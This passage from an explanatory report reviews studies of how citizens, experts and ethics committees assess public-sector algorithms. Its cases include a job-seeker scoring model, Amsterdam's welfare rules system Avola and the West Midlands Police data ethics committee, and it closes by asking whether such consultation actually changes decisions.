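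People who worked alone understood the details better than people in groups. On average, they answered about three of the four questions correctly, compared with about two in groups. They often calculated Harald's score exactly, while every group guessed. Education may explain part of the gap, since 11 of the 12 people who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. But one group of only graduates also gave up on the calculation.

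Asking people whether they understood the system was a poor test of whether they did. After the explanations, 20 of the 43 participants rated their understanding the same as before, 12 higher and 11 lower. But some who reported no improvement said in conversation that they understood the system better. They seem to have raised their standards once they saw how much there was to know. To check whether a briefing worked, an agency should therefore ask officials to work through a case, as these participants did with Harald.

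The explanations and discussions changed people's minds in both directions. Fourteen people supported deployment before and 13 afterwards, but 13 people switched, seven against the system and six in favour. Twenty people became more confident in their decision and eight less confident. One of the two people who had asked for the most explanations switched to "no" because he or she still did not know how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with a score. That loss of confidence seems healthy, because the question matters and the explanations had not answered it.

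### How groups reached their decisions

Seven of the eight groups rejected the algorithm. In one, from a civil society organisation, a member had supported it until seeing the weights, which favoured men over women and counted care duties only against women. The member thought this belonged to "a time that should be long gone". Three of the group's four members changed their votes to "no". The researchers point out that this member had a lot of influence and might have swayed the group the other way just as easily.

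The only group to approve the algorithm was made up of retired volunteers, who mostly read about the data and paid little attention to the weights. One said that such systems would come whether people liked them or not. Another voted yes "not because I've changed my mind" but because the group needed an answer.

The groups' decisions also hid dissent. In one group of job-seekers, three of the five members supported deployment in both of their anonymous votes, yet the group decided against it. In each of three other groups that decided against deployment, one member switched to yes in the final vote. An official who received only the eight group decisions would think opinion was more one-sided than it was.

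The explanations worked worst for the job-seekers, who had the most at stake. In two groups, job-seekers had trouble with the texts and did not get much help from one another. One compared the language to court letters, in which they understood every word but not the context. Another said "I'm too stupid for that". The counsellors and trainers mostly knew and trusted their colleagues, and one of their groups answered all four questions correctly.

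Schmude and colleagues recommend combining the two settings so that people can study the details alone and exchange views in a group. They also suggest asking someone to argue the opposing side. Both ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them. It also had no group that discussed the algorithm without the explanations, so its results do not distinguish the effect of reading from the effect of talking.

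These results may not apply to officials. The participants had no responsibility for the outcome, while an agency leader may have promised savings or may fear blame for a mistake. The participants mostly talked as equals, whereas a caseworker may have to contradict her manager. They also received explanations from researchers with nothing to sell, while officials usually hear from a developer or vendor who wants approval.

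Officials also have some advantages over the study's participants, since they know the agency's rules, can demand more information and usually have longer than 40 minutes. The participants most like officials were the job counsellors and managers, but even their decisions would not lead to a system being deployed. The finding most likely to hold for officials is that agreement in a meeting can conceal private doubts, because rank gives people another reason to keep quiet. An agency could check for such doubts at almost no cost by holding an anonymous vote before and after the discussion.

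### Presenting a model to subject experts

Someone has to present the system before people can discuss it. In *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues studied such presentations at a large pharmaceutical company. They interviewed seven data scientists and six subject experts. The experts worked in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance, and used models but did not build them.

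The typical data scientist mentioned performance measures 11 times in an interview, and the typical expert three or four times. The experts wanted to know what a score meant for their own work and when the model would fail. One expert said people were often too embarrassed to admit they were lost. A data scientist kept definitions on the last slides in case anyone asked, but this would not help people who were too embarrassed to ask.

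The researchers derived nine guidelines from the interviews. Three are about charts, which should include notes that explain the point, compare the model with current practice, and show visually what each measure means. Three are about the model's faults. Presenters should explain unusual errors, describe the training data, and state the weaknesses openly. The other three are about the audience. Presenters should start slowly, send definitions in advance, and use realistic examples.

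About six months later, four of the six experts watched two presentations. In one, the presenter used a table of measures to compare two models that predicted cars' fuel economy. In the other, the presenter followed the guidelines to compare two models of house prices. The experts rated how much each addition helped, on a scale from 1 to 7. Examples of the new model's mistakes scored 6.75, and a coloured chart of errors in different parts of the data scored 7. A bar chart of individual errors scored 2.75 because the experts did not understand what it was meant to show.

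The test was very small, and everyone saw the improved presentation second. The new model was the better one in both presentations, so the test could not show whether the guidelines help people reject a bad model, as officials often need to do. The experts worked for the same company as the data scientists and probably shared the company's aims more than a council would share a vendor's.

The advice is still useful for the factual part of a decision. A developer presenting the benefits model could show one application the model flags correctly and one it flags wrongly, then compare the model's results with those of the staff's current method for choosing applications. This comparison would supply a baseline, which the FactSheet does not call for.

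### Mapping how a system could fail

A good presentation of a model may still leave out what happens after the model makes a mistake. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for Avola, a system that applies hand-coded legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The city was already using Avola, and Avola's developers took no part in the study, but an agency could use the same method to review a system before approving it.

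The eight participants were four city employees, two people from civil society organisations, and two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about the city. The researchers began with a diagram based mainly on the city's public algorithm register. Six participants then attended three-hour workshops, where they added to the diagram and marked what they did not understand.

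The researchers analysed the results with a method from industrial safety engineering. An analyst names a loss to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone welfare, and diagrams who controls each part of the process and what information they receive. The analyst then looks for actions that could lead to the loss and combines them into a scenario.

One such scenario starts with an out-of-date record, which causes Avola to recommend a wrongful refusal. The caseworker accepts it, perhaps because overruling Avola means writing a justification that other staff will check. The resident complains, and the city passes the complaint to the same caseworker. Nobody counts such complaints, so nobody notices a pattern and asks the company for a correction. The register mentions both the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure, but it does not show that the same error might get past both.

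People noticed different gaps depending on their jobs. Staff from civil society organisations asked who had carried out the risk assessments, because the register listed only the city as the assessor. City employees explained that the aldermen rely on the results of such assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. The ombudsman's staff added the least and felt that the diagram left out the human side.

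The researchers also obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. Under error measures, the city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. By asking how the city counted errors, an alderman might have discovered that it did not count them.

The scenarios are possibilities, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But an agency can act on a scenario without proof of harm. For example, it could start counting complaints before launch, which would take less work than reconstructing the errors afterwards.

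### The West Midlands data ethics committee

West Midlands Police has a team of data scientists, the Data Analytics Lab, whose projects include models that predict reoffending. Since 2019 the lab has presented its projects to a data ethics committee, the first of its kind in British policing. The committee belongs to the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019) reserved places for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four local residents who needed no particular qualifications.

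The committee meets about every three months. It can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information, or advise the force whether to continue something it has already tried. The chief constable makes the final decision. The commissioner's office publishes most of the committee's papers and minutes.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people from the committee, six from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. The study is not independent, because Oswald chairs the committee and the commissioner's office helped find participants, but it does report criticism from both sides.

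The committee and the lab had trouble establishing who should answer which questions. The committee wanted to know what officers would do with a prediction, but lab staff said they had no control over this. One police interviewee thought the officers who wanted a tool, rather than a data scientist, should have to argue to the committee why the force needed it. The July 2021 minutes record a complaint that it was "really hard" to judge a model's ethical impact without knowing how the force would use it.

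The Dutch developers who built a poverty model without knowing its purpose had a similar problem. Oswald and colleagues were surprised that the lab felt unable to explain the purpose of its own projects, since the purpose should influence the design. A senior officer is supposed to attend when necessary to explain the operational side. An agency that copies this arrangement should probably refuse to review a project unless both the developer and the future user attend.

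One committee member said that the lab sometimes did not really understand the committee's criticism, so it made changes that did not solve the problem. Another believed that the committee improved almost everything it considered. Specific questions seem to have worked best. When the committee asked whether the inputs to a model that predicts reoffending could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity, the lab ran a test and reported that they could not.

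Some interviewees complained that projects did not come back to the committee after the force started using them. Members therefore could not easily learn whether their advice had worked or whether they had worried about the wrong things. One police interviewee thought the committee paid too much attention to privacy and discrimination and too little to the harm a tool might prevent.

### Whether consultation changes anything

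The main objection to all these methods is that an agency can use them to absorb dissent by hearing people's concerns, making a few adjustments, and going ahead with the system. A community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies often put off involving the public until "the tool is already created" and had a history of not following up. Amsterdam's Participation Council got some inputs removed but could not prevent the pilot. Pandey and Saxena argue that Allegheny County's consultations never addressed whether to score families at all.

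Consultation might even leave opponents worse off. If they take part, the agency can tell a council that it has heard their views, and they may find it harder to campaign against a process they joined. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) record one speaker praising the committee and saying that the region had faced minimal concerns about data and AI in policing. The committee may have fixed problems before they caused concern, or its existence may have reassured people who would otherwise have asked questions.

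Defenders can reply that the West Midlands committee has helped stop projects. One was a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence. A police interviewee described its output as a 54% prediction that a named person would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. The committee repeatedly said this was not good enough. The true figure turned out to be much lower, because a coding error had inflated the original, and the project ended, partly because of the committee's criticism. The error might have ended it anyway, but the committee had already objected to the higher figure.

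Other projects went ahead with changes. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, published under the committee's newer name, describes a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After the panel raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a real person and gave them a way to reach one. The panel also asked to see a model of stalking risk again after further development, because it might produce many false positives and false negatives. This is the panel's own account of its influence, but the changes are specific enough for outsiders to check.

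These examples show that consultation can lead to changes. They would not satisfy someone who thinks the police should not predict crimes at all, because the committee's objections to the violence and stalking models were largely about accuracy, and more accurate versions might have passed.

One police interviewee made the opposite complaint, that finished tools were sitting unused because people were waiting for the committee's permission, although it had no power to give or refuse it. If so, the committee's advice carries more weight in practice than it does formally. That weakens the charge of tokenism but makes accountability a problem, because the public cannot vote out an appointed committee. The chief constable could solve this by publishing a decision on each project, with reasons for following or rejecting the advice.

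Before agreeing to attend a discussion, people can ask whether the agency has already signed a contract, whether the group may recommend rejecting the system, and who will reply in writing. If the answers are poor, opponents may achieve more through a council vote or a court case. An agency that still wants them to attend could publish a list of every system that earlier groups advised it to reject, and what it did next.
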